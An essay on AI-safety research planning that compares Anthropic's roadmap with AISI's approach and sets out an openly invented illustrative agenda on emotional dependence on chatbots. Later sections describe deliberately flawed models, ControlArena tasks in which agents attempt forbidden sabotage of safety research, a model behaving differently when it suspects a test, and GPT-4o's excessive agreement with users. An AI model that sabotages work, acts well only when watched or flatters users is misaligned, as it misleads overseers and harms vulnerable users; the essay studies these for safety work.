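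The roadmap reveals less about how Anthropic chose its goals. It refers to threat models, red-teaming, bug bounties and intelligence about attackers. It also states that AI could plausibly do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, but doesn't give a probability or explain how Anthropic arrived at that date. The public version omits some passages for security and commercial reasons. On 19 October Anthropic retired its only alignment goal, which concerned whether its models follow the principles it has written for them, and said it was still considering what should replace it.

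In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that these are public goals rather than commitments. That limits what outsiders can demand, but a goal with a date and a test of success is still easier to check than a research topic. AISI explains better than Anthropic how it looks for risks, but is less clear about what it intends to finish and when. Neither provides the estimates of likelihood and severity that would explain why it prioritized these risks.

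### An illustrative five-year agenda on emotional dependence

AISI runs laboratory studies of one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and none of Anthropic's five dated goals concerns such bonds. The evidence so far is mainly company estimates, short studies and disputed individual cases, so a longer programme could add a good deal. Every date, sum, threshold and result in this example is invented.

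The agenda defines people as dependent if they have repeatedly tried and failed to use a chatbot less, and have lost sleep, work or contact with others because of their use. The agenda has a budget of €10 million.

| Work | Dates | Budget | Main users of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly prevalence survey | October 2027 to October 2031 | €1.5 million | Health ministries |
| Longitudinal study | January 2028 to December 2030 | €3 million | Psychologists and app designers |
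| Trials of design changes | January 2029 to December 2030 | €2.5 million | App companies and regulators |
| Support for affected users | July 2027 to December 2031 | €1.5 million | Helplines and doctors |
| Search for related harms | January 2027 to December 2031 | €0.5 million | The agenda's planners |
| Reserve for expansion | As needed | €1 million | |

The survey covers 10,000 randomly chosen people aged 16 or over. If 2% are dependent, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 3% would be clear but a rise to 2.3% could be chance. Researchers also interview 200 of the participants in depth to check that the questionnaire correctly identifies who is dependent.

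The longitudinal study follows 6,000 people for three years, including 2,000 who have never used a chatbot for personal conversation. If 600 of those 2,000 start, researchers can compare each person's loneliness before and after. Even if 5% of the new users became dependent, there would be only 30 cases, too few to compare different kinds of chatbot. The main outcome is therefore the time people spend with others, which researchers can measure for everyone. The before-and-after comparison can't prove what caused a change, because someone may start using a chatbot just after a divorce that would have made them lonelier anyway.

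Randomised trials can separate a chatbot's effect on users from the effects of other events in their lives, such as a divorce. One version of an app might omit messages urging users to stay, and another might suggest calling a friend. Casper and Mindermann recommend introducing changes gradually, as in clinical trials, so the researchers will begin with 200 volunteers. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in new cases from 5% to 4%, they would then need about 6,700 people in each group. Only an app company could provide that many. If none has agreed by 30 June 2028, the researchers will test stronger changes on volunteers at high risk. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take only about 430 people per group.

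Support begins before the survey, the longitudinal study and the trials because people already need help, and counsellors can offer it before anyone fully understands the cause. The team compares people in an eight-week programme with people on a waiting list. It also studies what helps people when a company closes an app or changes an AI companion's personality.

### Dated reviews and indicators

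The planners meet on 31 March each year from 2028 to 2031 and apply rules that they wrote before the work began.

| Review | Observation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | More than 3% of people are dependent | Expand: use the reserve to add 1,500 people to the longitudinal study |
| 2028 | Fewer than 0.5% are dependent, and interviews reveal few missed cases | Redirect: replace the general survey with studies of high-risk groups |
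| 2029 | Over half of dependent people mainly use talking devices, not apps | Redirect: move the trials to those devices |
| 2030 | New users lose less than 15 minutes a week with other people | Stop: end the follow-up early and spend the money on support |
| 2031 | A design change prevents more than 20% of new cases | Expand: spend what remains on getting companies to adopt it |
| 2031 | A design change prevents less than 5% of new cases | Stop: drop that change |

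A rule applies only if the whole margin of error lies beyond the threshold. In the first survey, a result of 3.4% would trigger expansion, but 3.1% would not. The team also pauses a trial whenever serious distress increases among participants.

Some indicators will still give false alarms. If an agenda has ten indicators, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each of four reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The planners may therefore overrule an indicator, but they have to publish their reasons. Otherwise they could keep a favourite project going by explaining away every bad result.

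Harms can also change between reviews. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it. The planners could hold an extra review if such posts double within three months. However, the researchers who analysed these old posts knew what to look for. Someone following hundreds of topics at the time might have missed the rise, or seen many others that turned out not to matter.

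### Deliberately created failures

Researchers can study dependence by following people it already affects. When a harm has no natural cases, they can create the failure under controlled conditions. They may train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask auditors who don't know about the flaw to examine the model. Anthropic has used such models to test its safety arguments, though less extensively than it had planned. AISI has built ControlArena, a set of environments that imitate AI developers' code and computer systems. Researchers give an AI agent in these environments a legitimate task and a forbidden one, such as sabotaging safety research, and record whether the safeguards stop the forbidden task.

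These experiments show whether a safeguard can catch a known failure. They are less informative about natural failures, which may be harder to find. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and auditors find nothing. If they catch 90% of such flaws, as they did with the planted ones, the chance falls to about 2%. If they catch only 30% of natural flaws, the chance is still about 15%.

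A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. AISI plans more realistic exercises, including some in which researchers alter the attacking model internally instead of just giving it hostile instructions. Earlier experiments used language models in place of human reviewers, and AISI is also interested in studying real reviewers.

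Researchers can check how realistic their deliberately flawed models are by comparing them with natural failures when these occur. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect how excessively its GPT-4o model agreed with users, sometimes about self-harm. A team that has built a deliberately flattering chatbot to develop a test could try the same test on that version of GPT-4o. If the test detects flattery in the team's chatbot but not in GPT-4o, the team has copied the wrong features. Even a test that detects both can't show how a year of flattery affects a lonely person, so it can't replace the longitudinal study.

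### Shorter lead times with AI

AI can already speed up some safety research. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with its bug bounties on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic judged its own system and hasn't yet published the details, but the comparison is stronger evidence than a general claim that AI saves time.

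Finding a way past a safeguard is easy to automate because the system can test each attempt immediately. Much of the dependence agenda has to wait longer for results. Suppose the longitudinal study needs 12 months of preparation, 36 months of follow-up and 6 months of analysis. If AI made the preparation and analysis four times as fast, the total would fall by only a quarter, from 54 months to about 40. Companies and regulators would still need time to act on the results.

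If AI saves a year of research but also brings the harm forward by a year, a project that would have finished a year too late will still be a year too late. Researchers also have to spend time checking the AI's work because, as AISI points out, an AI doing research could be honest and still be wrong. Planners should therefore shorten a lead time only for stages where someone has measured how much time AI saves.

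### Judging foresight when prevention works

If few people become dependent on chatbots by 2031, the agenda's planners may claim success, and their critics may say the danger was exaggerated. To distinguish between these explanations, planners can record two forecasts of dependence before testing a safeguard, one with the safeguard and one without it.

Suppose planners predict that 8% of heavy users will become dependent within a year in the ordinary app and 4% in the redesigned one. The trial finds 5% and 3%. The planners overestimated the danger, but the redesign still prevented 40% of cases. They could not have learned either fact from the 3% alone. If every user will eventually get the new design, the company can introduce it in random order and use those still waiting as the comparison group.

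A danger that affects everyone at once may not allow a clean comparison. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to repair software that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, even in countries that had prepared much less. This suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, but those countries also used software that others had already repaired.

Researchers can still measure whether a defence weakens a step on the way to the harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a British government service has helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in its systems from 50 days to eight. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting each open weakness. Out of 1,000 weaknesses, they would exploit about 395 within 50 days but only 77 within eight. If the daily chance is 0.01%, the numbers are about five and one. Faster repairs help in both cases,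 but how much they help depends on the likelihood of attack, which somebody has to estimate separately.

Near misses provide some of the missing evidence, because they show that a danger was real and which defence stopped it. The British government plans to include near-miss reporting in a new cybersecurity law. As with incident counts, a fall in reported near misses could just mean that fewer people are reporting them.

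It is harder to judge whether a check that never finds anything is worth keeping. Anthropic used to run an extra review of its training data for conflicts with its written principles, and stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. That may have been sensible, but the review would also have found nothing new if it overlooked the same faults as the other checks. One way to test this is to hide 20 faulty examples in the data and record which ones each check catches. If the extra review and the existing checks catch the same 18, dropping the review loses little. If the review catches five that the others miss, it is worth keeping, even though it has not yet caught anything extra in the real data.
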